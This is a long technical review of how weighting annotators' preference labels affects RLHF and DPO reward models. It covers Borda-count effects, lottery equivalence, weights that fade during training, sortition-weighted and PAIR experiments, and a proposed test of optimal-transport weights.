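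Knowing which labels came from the same person does help. If everyone judges the pair twice, independently each time, 40% of people in the first population choose response 1 both times, compared with 31% in the second. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels like this to estimate how much utilities vary between people, and they add the variance to DPO's formula for the preference rate:

$$p \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta_u)$$

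Here $\Delta_u$ is one person's utility gap and $\bar\Delta$ is the mean. In the first population, $\sigma(-0.25)$ is 43.8%, which is 11.5 points below the true rate. The variance term recovers 7.2 of those points, so the correction is useful but incomplete. The two labels don't have to be for the same prompt, because a model trained on many such pairs can estimate the variance for new ones. The developer only has to keep annotator identifiers.

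If every type of person labels every comparison, one method recovers the mean utility gap exactly, but it discards nearly all the data. Suppose there are four equally common types, and three favour response 1 by 1 unit of utility while the fourth favours response 2 by 4. All four choose response 1 in 0.70% of cases and response 2 in 1.91%. The log of the ratio of the first rate to the second is −1, and dividing by the number of types gives −0.25, exactly the mean utility gap. The types disagree in the other 97.4% of comparisons, which the method discards. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the language model directly and converges to the right answer must also discard the comparisons where types disagree.

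They tried the method on Llama-3-8B with three types of simulated annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. A reward model trained on anonymous labels matched the average utility's ranking of responses in 89.6% of test cases, and one trained on unanimous labels matched it in 93.9%. They got the unanimous labels by drawing new choices from the simulated annotators until all three agreed, which would be expensive with real annotators.

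A less wasteful approach is to train a reward model for each type and average the scores by population share. The survey method described earlier averages predicted preference rates instead. In the 75–25 example, averaging the rates gives 0.553, and averaging the scores gives −0.25. Averaging scores works only if the developer can tell who belongs to which type. Age and education predict individual preferences poorly, so a separate model for each age group would probably still mix people who care a lot with people who hardly care.

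### The Borda count

With more than two possible responses, the outcome also depends on which ones the developer puts in front of annotators. Suppose the developer draws both responses in a comparison independently from a distribution $D$. When the reward model can give each response its own score, setting the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of response $y$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{y'} D(y')\,\sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) = \sum_{y'} D(y')\,P(y \succ y')$$

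The right-hand side is the normalised Borda count, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to a randomly drawn alternative. It is named after a voting rule that gives candidates a point for every rival ranked below them. The left-hand side increases with $r(y)$, so the reward model ranks responses by their Borda counts. Shirali and colleagues prove the same for DPO. Weighting the annotators replaces the pool's Borda count with the population's.

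The Borda count can favour a response that nobody likes much. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, three equally common types judge summaries:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility, but it wins 50.3% of comparisons against either of the others, so it gets the highest score.

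Another of their examples shows that the choice of alternatives can change which response ranks first. Half the people give responses A, B and C utilities of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. A and B are equally common in the data. B ranks first when C makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but A ranks first when C makes up 4%. People's preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more labels would not resolve the difference.

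To see how often this might happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues analysed 1,519 questions from Pew surveys, treating the answer options as responses. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136. In half of those 306 cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. They inferred utilities from how many people in each political group chose each answer, which treats the group's members as alike, so the 20% is only a rough guide. But even with perfectly weighted annotators, a developer who changes the models that generate the responses could still get a different ranking.

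### Which outcomes could weights reach?

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) ask what reweighting could achieve if a developer could choose any weights. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response, and that training and deployment have the same mix of queries, where a query is a prompt with two candidate responses.

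Under these assumptions, training on pooled labels depends on the data only through the label frequency on each query. The resulting model has the same effect on everyone's average welfare as a lottery that draws a random annotator for each query and copies that person's choice. If the weights are the same for every query, as transport weights are, each annotator's chance of being drawn equals their weight. With correct transport weights, the lottery is therefore equivalent to drawing from the population instead of the annotator pool.

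The lottery has some appeal because it limits manipulation. If annotators always choose the response they prefer, nobody can gain by misreporting. If their choices are partly random, as in the Bradley–Terry model, someone with a mild preference can gain by choosing the same side every time. But no one can exert more influence than their weight allows, whereas averaging reported utilities would set no such limit.

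However, Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the lottery can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible average welfare when a few people care strongly and everyone else leans slightly the other way. The losses in their four datasets were moderate. One dataset contained 2,387 people's preferences over language model responses. Some of these people were worse off under the lottery than if the model had picked between the responses at random, and the same was true under standard RLHF and when the model maximised average welfare.

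The comparison with a lottery also requires the model to give response 1 with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, which is 55% in the 75–25 example. But a language model optimised with $\beta = 0.1$, starting from even odds, would give it 89% of the time, so the minority would get its preferred answer far less often than in the lottery.

Weights that vary by query as well as by person can recover a much wider range of preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that such weights can recover a set of preferences if and only if its utility gap on every query lies between the smallest and largest individual gaps on that query. Every weighted average of people's preferences meets this condition, including the plain average. The table applies this condition to the earlier example and to a second comparison in which the strengths are reversed.

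| | Comparison 1 | Comparison 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (75%) favours response 1 by | 1 | 4 |
| Minority (25%) favours response 2 by | 4 | 1 |
| Mean utility gap | −0.25 | +2.75 |
| Gap learned with population weights | +0.21 | +1.41 |
| Majority weight needed to learn the mean | 59% | 94% |

No single weight for the majority gives the right answer on both comparisons. To calculate the 59% and the 94%, the developer would need to know both groups' utilities, and could then average those directly. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not how to find them from anonymous labels.

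At the other extreme, equal weights allow at most one outcome. The population's choices determine one frequency per query, and each frequency determines one score gap. There may be no set of preferences over the chosen features that produces all of those gaps.

Transport weights lie between these extremes. For the same reason, any particular set of them also allows at most one exact outcome. A developer can change the outcome by changing the weights, but 1,000 annotators provide only 999 free weights to cover perhaps 100,000 comparisons. Transport sets these weights to match traits, without using anyone's preferences. It can raise the minority's weight from, say, 10% in the pool to its true 25%, but matching traits gives no basis for raising it to the 41% that would give the average utility on the first comparison.

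These results are exact only when developers train a last layer on top of fixed features. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that the results are approximate if training also changes the features, as it usually does in a reward model.

### When annotators write the prompts

Constant weights have another drawback if annotators choose what to ask about, because weighting a person up also weights up that person's topics. In the earlier example, the pool is 80% group A and 20% group B, while the population is half and half. Suppose 10% of group A's prompts and 40% of group B's are about pensions. On every topic, group A still prefers response 1 70% of the time and group B 30%, so the population's rate is 50%.

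| | Pensions | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Group B's share of labels, unweighted | 50% | 14% |
| Group B's share of labels, weighted | 80% | 40% |
| Rate for response 1, unweighted | 50% | 64% |
| Rate for response 1, weighted | 38% | 54% |

The weights improve the estimate on other topics but distort the one on pensions, which was already right. They also raise pension prompts' share of the training loss from 16% to 25%. The developer may want this, since 38% is the correct figure if the model should answer pension questions as the people who ask them would like. If the model should reflect the whole population on every topic, the developer needs separate weights for each topic. These would leave everyone's influence unchanged on pensions and multiply group B's by 3.5 on other topics.

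How serious this is depends on how much topics differ between groups. Kirk and colleagues sorted 70% of PRISM's opening prompts into 22 topics. Some topics were significantly more common in certain groups, but people from a wide range of backgrounds wrote prompts on every topic. Small differences may still matter, because models respond to topics. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) compared language models' answers to pairs of PRISM participants, and the answers consistently differed more when the two people had discussed different topics.

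In PRISM, the responses also depend on the participant, because after the first turn both come from the model that the participant rated highest. Giving a group more weight therefore gives more weight to responses from its favourite models, and the Borda result implies that this alone can change the ranking.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat the problem as confounding, in which a hidden factor affects both the question and the judgement. For example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon and like them more than other people do. A reward model that does not account for expertise may learn to reward jargon for everyone who asks about medicine.

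They tested an extreme case with a version of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data in which Siththaranjan and colleagues had added artificial labels, so that each pair of responses was judged on both objectives. They then varied how often a labeller's objective matched the type of prompt. When it always matched, all three of their reward models were less than 55% accurate on mismatched examples, such as a harmlessness judgement on an ordinary request for help. This was barely better than guessing, even though the models received the labeller's objective as an input. Accuracy improved as the training data included more mismatched examples. Changes to the model's architecture also helped, but they couldn't make up for having no mismatched examples at all.

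Transport weights have the same limitation. If only older annotators ask about pensions, reweighting their labels can't show what younger people would want. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call random assignment of prompts and responses across a representative population the gold standard. A cheaper version would let annotators write prompts, then give many of those prompts to other annotators to judge.

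Random assignment doesn't guarantee that the model generalises to new kinds of responses. In another of their experiments, everyone shared one reward function, which depended on how truthful a response was and how well it followed instructions. The reward model was trained on data where these two qualities had a correlation of 0.6. It was 67.8% accurate on similar new examples, but 59.7% accurate on examples where the correlation was negative. Exact weights can correct whose preferences the labels reflect, but a model can still learn to predict those preferences from the wrong feature of the text.

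### Weights that fade during training

So far, the reward model has had to fit a compromise between conflicting labels. A large network trained on only one label per comparison may be able to fit every label, whatever the weights.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found this problem in ordinary classifiers. They trained networks on 10,000 images to tell cats from dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights no longer had a clear relationship to that number. The result was similar when they flipped 5% of the labels, because the network memorised the errors.

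The loss on a single label with weight $w$ is $w\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is now the chosen response's score lead over the rejected one. Any positive weight pushes $\Delta$ upwards without limit, and a larger weight only makes it rise faster. Suppose each comparison's $\Delta$ can change independently and training follows the gradient. When a group B label with weight 2.5 has reached $\Delta = 2.0$, a group A label with weight 0.625 has reached 0.8. Much later the values are 7.8 and 6.4, and the model predicts both labels with near certainty.

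*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a theoretical explanation. When a linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly, training converges on the boundary with the widest margin to the nearest examples. Tripling an example's weight is like including it three times, which doesn't move that boundary. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to methods that update the example weights during training. It also shows that a little regularisation doesn't help if the network can still fit the training data.

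Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attributed the problem to the loss function rather than the size of the network. The logistic loss shrinks exponentially as the gap grows, so the examples with the smallest gaps come to dominate training. With a loss that shrinks more slowly, like $1/\Delta$, the weights keep their effect, and test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with the usual weighted loss. But a reward model trained this way would no longer learn the log-odds of the label frequency, so a developer would have to recalibrate its scores before reading them as preference rates.

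Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explained why weights help early in training. They trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, it learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training with or without weights eventually leads to the same solution, so the benefit depends on stopping early.

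Developers usually stop training reward models early. Cohere's report on its language model, *Command A* (2025), says that the company's reward models memorised so much that performance collapsed on a second pass through the same data. The developers therefore made a single pass through about 4 million lower-quality examples before training on about 350,000 better ones. Developers typically fine-tune BERT, an older language model, for three or four passes, but Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. Weights probably affect a reward model trained for one pass, though perhaps not by the amount the developer intended. No published experiment seems to track how the effect of annotator weights changes as a reward model trains.

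When several annotators judge the same comparison and disagree, the weights keep their effect however long training lasts, because no score gap can fit both labels. The loss is lowest when the model's predicted preference probability matches the weighted frequency of the labels. But according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), developers commonly merge such labels by majority vote. A weighted 55–45 split then becomes a single label for the response with 55%, which removes the frequency that the weights were meant to correct.

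Developers can avoid this by training on the weighted frequency $p_w$ itself as a "soft" label. The weights are then part of the target, so fitting the data perfectly means reproducing them. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that soft labels also significantly improved performance when training on the clearest preferences. Without them, the reward model's training loss quickly fell to zero and the model learned superficial patterns. The paper's soft labels reflected general uncertainty, however. To set $p_w$ for a particular comparison, a developer needs several people's labels on it, or a model that predicts them.

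With only one label per comparison, the other remedies have costs:

- **Dropping labels.** Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples from one class had a lasting effect even though weighting did not. To balance eight A annotators and two B annotators, a developer would have to discard six of the ten.
- **Penalising large parameters.** L2 regularisation restored some of the weights' effect in the same experiments, whereas dropout, another common form of regularisation, did not. A group's influence would then depend on the strength of the penalty as well as on its population share.
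- **Training only the last layer.** *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies weighting in this setting, where the trainable part is too small to fit every example. A reward model's last layer typically has a few thousand parameters, far fewer than the number of labels, but it can only use features that the rest of the network already provides.

A developer can check whether the weights have changed the reward model by having the whole annotator pool judge a few hundred contested comparisons that are kept out of training. If the model's predicted rates $\sigma(\Delta)$ on these comparisons are closer to the unweighted frequencies than to the weighted ones, then even if the weighted pool matches the census well, the weights have had little effect.

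## What have experiments with reweighted feedback found?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that uses optimal transport to match annotators' traits to a population's and trains a reward model with the resulting weights. The closest test weighted PRISM participants by their chances in a lottery for a citizens' assembly. A language model trained with those weights beat one trained without them in 52% of comparisons. Other researchers have used simulated annotators or trained models on one demographic group at a time. Their results suggest that weights can correct predicted preference rates, but that a model's overall behaviour changes only a little.

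### What existing methods transport

Researchers already use optimal transport to build reward models, but for purposes other than reweighting annotators. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes methods that match the steps of an agent's behaviour to those in an expert's demonstration, without involving annotators. The methods then give a higher reward to steps with a low transport cost.

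*Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modeling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer. It aims for a reward model that reflects a whole population instead of a select group of annotators. The model, DPRM, predicts what share of a crowd would put a response in each of six categories, from "helpful and harmless" (a reward of 1) to "not helpful and harmful" (−3). The training loss is the cost of moving the predicted shares onto the actual ones, where the cost between two categories is the difference in their rewards.

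Suppose 90% of people find a response helpful and harmless, and the other 10% rate it harmless but only neutral in helpfulness (0.5). If the model wrongly places that 10% in "not helpful but harmless" (−1), the loss is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. If it places them in the worst category, the loss is 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35. The usual cross-entropy loss treats the two errors alike.

However, the actual shares are an unweighted average over whoever gave labels, so DPRM would learn a skewed crowd's judgments as closely as a representative one's. The researchers also lacked data from a real crowd, so they had a commercial language model play various personas. A developer could combine the two uses of transport by weighting the annotators first and then training DPRM on the weighted shares.

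Another method, SelectiveRM, matches a reward model's predictions to noisy labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that a transport plan that must use every label forces the model to fit the mistaken ones. The conference version, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Feedback*, therefore relaxes that requirement. This might help with careless labels, which population weights can't correct. But sincere labels from a rare group may also look like errors, so a developer who used SelectiveRM with population weights would have to check whose labels SelectiveRM ignores.

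The remaining methods apply transport to responses and scores. *APLOT* (2025) uses it to set the margin by which the preferred response should outscore the rejected one. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) uses it to weight each token, or piece of a word, in DPO. *PLOT* (2026) also brings transport into preference learning, and mentions a method that computes transport costs between whole batches of data. None of these methods changes how much one annotator counts relative to another.

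### Weights from a citizens' assembly lottery

Organisers of citizens' assemblies often choose members by lottery, subject to quotas. Many panels can meet the same quotas, so organisers need a rule for how likely each panel should be. The LEXIMIN algorithm makes the lowest chance of selection for any person as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. Sana and colleagues used it to compute a lottery over panels of 145 PRISM participants whose mix of seven traits is close to that of American adults.

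One model was trained only on feedback from the members of a single panel drawn by lottery. Another was trained on feedback from everyone, with each person's weight equal to their chance of being selected in the lottery. That chance is higher for people from groups that are scarce in PRISM, so the weights have roughly the same effect as raking.

The researchers trained Llama models of three sizes with DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, so there was no separate reward model. They also trained on PRISM's representative American sample and on all participants without weights. To score the models, they used a "constitution" of 75 rules that about 1,000 American adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each rule and ranked the five models' answers to each question five times, with the answers in a different order each time.

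The scores below are the average number of the other four models that a model outranked.

| Training data | People | Preference pairs | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One drawn panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's American sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Everyone, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
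| No preference training | 0 | 0 | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons between the 8B models, the weighted model beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time (95% interval: 50.6% to 53.4%). The panel's model beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time (60.2% to 63.4%).

The weights had a small benefit, which may be due to chance. At 8B, they added 0.08 to the score, about a sixth of the 0.44 that training on the unweighted labels had added. The interval accounts for the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs. The best evidence against chance is that the weighted model scored higher at all three sizes, though this would happen one time in eight even if the weights had no effect.

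The judge's preferences could also explain the result. Longer answers won 53.7% of all the comparisons implied by the rankings, a bigger advantage than the weighting gave. For length alone to produce a 52% win rate, the weighted model's answers would have to be longer on about 77% of questions, so length could account for part of the difference but probably not all of it. The judge was consistent, with an average rank correlation of 0.78 between its rankings of the same answers, but Americans might have ranked them differently.

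The comparison may also mix two changes. For the weighted model and the panel's model, Sana and colleagues counted everyone equally before weighting, however many pairs each person supplied. They don't mention this step for the unweighted model. If they left it out, the 52% combines the effects of counting people equally and using representative weights. Counting people equally may not have mattered much, since participants supplied about 41 pairs each on average and most had a similar number of conversations. But the total effect is only two points, and a third model that counted people equally and used no other weights would have separated the two effects.

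The constitution may make the weights look less useful than they are. Most Americans, whatever their age or religion, probably support the rules that do well in a public vote, and composition bias is small where groups agree. A test on contested prompts could show a larger effect.

### Why did the panel beat the weights?

The panel's large lead looks like strong evidence for representative feedback, but the mathematics suggests otherwise. Let $\pi_i$ be person $i$'s chance of selection, $L_i(\theta)$ that person's average loss, and $k$ the size of the panel $S$. Averaging the panel's loss over all the panels that the lottery might draw gives

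$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in S} L_i(\theta)\Big] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i(\theta)$$

The right-hand side is the weighted loss. The two schemes therefore target the same mix of people on average, but the weighted one uses almost ten times as many people. The panel's model led the unweighted 8B model by 0.53 points, while the weighted model led it by 0.08. If only the mix of people mattered, the weighted model should have done at least as well as the panel's.

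The panel did better than the weights, though both come from the same LEXIMIN lottery. Sana and colleagues suggest that LEXIMIN helped the panel by giving people with rare combinations of traits a fair chance of inclusion and by treating people with the same traits equally. The weights also have both properties, so these properties can't explain the difference.

Repeated training on the same data is a more likely explanation. Every model trained for 3,538 steps, which meant two passes through the full data but about 20 through the panel's and 12 through the American sample's. The two models trained on these smaller datasets had the two highest scores at every model size. At 1B, training on everyone's unweighted labels raised the score by only 0.06, while training on the panel's raised it by 0.55. It's hard to see how a better mix of ages and religions could explain that difference, especially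 since weighting gave the same mix and added only 0.04.

The models also started as base models, which predict text and have not been trained to answer questions. Further passes through almost any set of preference labels might improve such a model's answers in ways that every group would notice.

The small datasets had changed the 8B model's parameters more than the large one had, so as a partial check, the researchers retrained on the small datasets with fewer steps to make the total change about equal. The order stayed the same, and the panel's lead over the unweighted model fell only from 0.53 to 0.50. But the retrained model had still been trained on each of the panel's pairs about 12 times. A better control would train a model for the same number of steps on data from 145 PRISM participants drawn at random, without quotas. If that model did nearly as well as the panel's, the quotas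 would explain little of the panel's lead.

Luck may also have contributed, because the equation describes the average over all possible panels and Sana and colleagues trained on only one. Kirk and colleagues found that using random samples of 100 participants, not much smaller than the panel of 145, added considerable noise to a ranking of PRISM's 21 language models. Training on five or ten different panels would show how much the result varies. Even then, the average of the trained models' scores could differ from the weighted model's score, because the equation holds only for a fixed set of parameters $\theta$, and each model ends training with different parameters.

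Nationality doesn't seem to explain the result. Only 56 of the 145 panellists were in PRISM's American study, yet the panel's model beat the one trained on PRISM's representative American sample in 57.6% of comparisons judged against an American constitution. Either nationality matters less than the seven traits in the quotas, or the scores mostly reflect something other than whose preferences the model learned.

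A later workshop paper, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds a second preference dataset and tests different panel sizes and ways of computing the weights. It concludes that the correction is "useful but dataset-dependent". The single panel again gave the best result on PRISM, but weighting was more competitive where using only a panel's labels would discard many higher-quality ones. This is consistent with the suspicion that the amount and quality of the data may have affected these scores at least as much as the mix of people did.

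### Simulated annotators with a known bias

Researchers rarely know what the right answer would have been with real annotators, so Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) simulated annotators in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. PAIR (population-aligned instance replication) computes post-stratification weights, scales them and rounds them to whole numbers, then copies each label that many times. A label that appears twice affects the loss in the same way as a label with a weight of two.

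They started with 3,000 tweets that real annotators had marked as offensive or not, and as hate speech or not. Let $p$ be the share who marked a given tweet as offensive. The simulated population is half type A, who mark the tweet with probability $p - b$, and half type B, who do so with probability $p + b$. The shift $b$ ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points. Away from the limits of 0 and 100%, the labels in the four training sets have these expected rates:

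| Training set | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet | Expected rate | Error when $b = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 | $p$ | 0 |
| Skewed, smaller | 6 | 3 | $p - b/3$ | −10 points |
| Skewed, larger | 9 | 3 | $p - b/2$ | −15 points |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each counted twice | $p$ | 0 |

The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, to classify the tweets, training it five times on each set. They measured calibration as the average gap between the model's predicted probability and $p$. For offensive language, the skewed models did worse as $b$ increased. The adjusted model did about as well as the representative one at every value of $b$, so counting each of three annotators of the scarcer type twice was a good substitute for having six.

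This is an easy case for weighting. The type B annotators in the skewed sets label exactly as type B people in the population do, so ignorability holds by design. Every tweet also has several labels that often conflict, so the effect of the weights doesn't fade during training as it can with one label per comparison.

The four models had nearly the same accuracy, measured by the F1 score. This score depends only on whether a prediction falls on the correct side of a cut-off. With a shift of 30 points and the larger skewed set, only tweets with a true rate between 50% and 65% would fall on the wrong side. A tweet that 70% of the population finds offensive would appear to have a rate of 55% and would still be classed as offensive.

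For a reward model, such an error matters much more than the F1 score indicates. Suppose that 70% of people prefer response 1, but a skewed pool of annotators leads the reward model to predict 60%. The reward model still correctly ranks response 1 higher, but with $\beta = 0.1$, the language model's odds of giving response 1 rise about 58-fold instead of 4,800-fold. Developers who compare weighted and unweighted reward models by accuracy alone could easily conclude that the weights have no effect.

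For hate speech, the adjustment didn't clearly improve either calibration or accuracy. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the design of their simulation and to the rarity of the label, which applied to only 16.7% of the original judgements. The way they measured calibration probably also contributed. Suppose none of the original annotators considered a tweet hateful, so $p = 0$, and the shift is 20 points. The rate for type A annotators can't fall below zero, so they mark the tweet as hateful 0% of the time, while type B annotators do so 20% of the time. The simulated population's rate is then 10%, but the benchmark is still $p = 0$. A model that learned the correct 10% would seem less well calibrated than one that learned 5% from the larger skewed set. This would explain why the representative model had the worst calibration for shifts between 10 and 20 points.

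The problem disappears for tweets that divided the original annotators, with $p$ between 40% and 60%. On the 360 such tweets for hate speech, the adjusted and representative models appeared to do better than the skewed ones in both calibration and accuracy. The sample is small, but the annotators' types should matter most for these tweets.

*Graph-Preference Learning*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, deals with a different source of skew. People who are well connected or active online are easier to recruit, so their views may count too much. The method uses the relationships among annotators to adjust each one's weight. On simulated networks and language-model preference data, it recovered the target population's preferences more accurately and reduced performance differences between language groups.

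Matching on age and education wouldn't necessarily correct this kind of skew. If annotators recruit their acquaintances, someone with 20 contacts in the pool is roughly ten times as likely to be invited as someone with two, even if they have the same age and education. A developer who recruits by referral could record each annotator's number of contacts and match on that too, but few populations have statistics on it.

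### Training on one group at a time

Reweighting changes the mix of groups, and at the extreme, all the feedback comes from a single group. Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested this case in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender. Participants didn't write their own prompts, so differences between groups can't come from what they asked about. The researchers then trained seven language models with DPO on ratings from one group at a time, with the same number of ratings from each group. GPT-4o-mini scored the results.

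| Comparison | Quality | Difference in score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings against men's | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |
| Liberals' against conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White raters' against Black raters' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |

Training on different groups' ratings produces different models, but the differences are small. In the same study, training on all the toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, about seven times the gap between models trained on women's and men's ratings. Reweighting by gender would change toxicity by less than that gap, because it only moves the model part of the way between those two models. If the effect is proportional to the groups' shares, reweighting a pool from 80% men to 50% would lower toxicity by about 0.01. All the prompts were about gender, so the effect on everyday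 requests would probably be smaller.

However, that estimate is an average and covers only one trait at a time. The study's scores also don't measure how well a model serves each group. Black participants rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than White participants did, so the two groups may understand the quality differently. GPT-4o-mini applied a single standard, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Its lower score for the model trained on Black participants' ratings therefore doesn't mean that Black users would find that model less emotionally aware.

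How the researchers combined conflicting ratings mattered more than who gave them. An average of 3.1 people rated each response, and they disagreed in about 85% of cases.

| How the ratings were combined | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average them | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

The advantage of keeping every rating over taking a majority vote seems to come mainly from preserving disagreement between annotators, rather than from having more examples. Keeping every rating gives the model about three times as many examples, but averaging did almost as well with one rating per response, the same number as majority voting. Annotator weights also rely on this disagreement, so a developer who merges labels by majority vote should probably change that before computing any weights.

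Kirk and colleagues studied a choice in which the groups' shares can matter more. They chose the language model that a sample of PRISM participants rated highest on average, then measured how well that choice suited everyone else. They repeated this many times with representative samples of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people, and with samples of 100 people who were all men, all White or all at least 45 years old.

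Smaller samples more often led to the choice of a model that suited the population badly. In the American data, samples of men also led to worse choices for the population than representative samples of the same size. But samples of 100 White people led to slightly better choices for the population as a whole than representative samples did, while leaving non-White people worse off.

That result counts against the hope that representative feedback will raise average satisfaction. One possible reason is that White participants were the majority, so sampling only them gave a less noisy estimate of what the majority wanted. Reweighting gives minorities their proper share of influence but lowers the effective sample size, which can make the estimate noisier, so the average person may gain little or even lose. An experiment that reports only the population average could therefore miss any benefit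 to the people the weights are meant to help.

No choice of model could have satisfied everyone, because even the most popular of the four had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's favourite.

### The missing experiment

An experiment on transport weights would need preference labels from people who represent some population and whose traits are known. The researcher would set aside some of these people as a target group and deliberately draw a skewed sample from the rest. The target group's labels would provide the correct answers, as in PAIR, but with real preferences.

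Two kinds of skew would be worth testing. In the first, every group is present but some are underrepresented. With a few broad traits, transport and post-stratification would give nearly the same weights, so the main question is whether reweighting helps at all. In the second, some groups are missing, such as older people without a degree, and the traits include exact age or a score on an attitude scale. Transport and raking give different weights in this case, and this is where transport could help most.

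The researcher would train several reward models on the same skewed sample, with the same number of steps:

| Weights | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Equal for every label | Shows what developers usually get |
| Equal for every person | Separates equal voices from representative weights |
| Raking | Shows whether a simpler method is enough |
| Free-source transport plan | Tests the nearest-annotator rule, with and without regularisation |
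| Sinkhorn divergence | Tests transport weights that correct for the blurring |
| Transport weights, shuffled at random among annotators | Shows what uneven weights do when they have no link to traits |

Another model, trained on a representative sample of the same size, would show the best result that weighting could achieve. The shuffled weights serve as a control. They have the same effective sample size as the real ones and should affect the course of training in a similar way, so a gain over them must come from matching the traits. Sana and colleagues' experiment lacked this control.

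Accuracy is the wrong measure here. Suppose the target population is evenly divided between two responses, but the unweighted model predicts that 62% prefer the first. Any prediction is right half the time on such a comparison, so a perfectly weighted model would have the same accuracy. Average log loss does distinguish them, at 0.693 for the correct prediction and 0.723 for the wrong one. The researcher would need about 530 labels from different people on comparisons like this one to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Distinguishing two weighting methods takes more labels, about 2,200 if one method predicts the correct rate of 56% and the other predicts 50%, as post-stratification and raking did in the age-and-education example.

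PRISM's American sample of 230 people is too small for this, and its participants mostly judged different prompts. The dataset introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) looks more suitable. It records annotators' gender, ethnicity, education and political orientation in several countries, and includes subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. In India, for example, men make up 69% of all annotators but 54% of the balanced subset, so the full set already has a real skew to correct. The researcher would have to keep the people used for scoring out of the training data and choose comparisons that many people had judged.

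Researchers should fix the regularisation strength and the distance between traits before anyone looks at the target people's labels. They should also repeat the whole procedure with different skewed samples and training runs, and report the loss for each group as well as for the population. Otherwise, the result could depend on one lucky sample, as it may have for the panel of 145.

A fair trial would also test spending the same budget on new labels. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) presents a method for choosing which labels to buy by estimating how much each would improve a weighted measure of people's welfare. Developers can give a chosen group extra weight in that measure. On a role-play dataset, models trained on labels chosen this way predicted preferences better than models trained on the same number of randomly chosen labels. If a hundred well-chosen labels from a missing group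 improve the reward model more than optimal transport does, a developer has little reason to look for other annotators to stand in for that group.

This would test only composition bias, because the skewed sample and the target group would come from the same recruitment process. To test ignorability as well, the researcher could give the same comparisons to a second target group, recruited from random postal addresses, whose members have never worked as annotators. If transport weights bring the reward model closer to the first target group but not to the second, annotators differ from other people in ways that their recorded traits don't capture.
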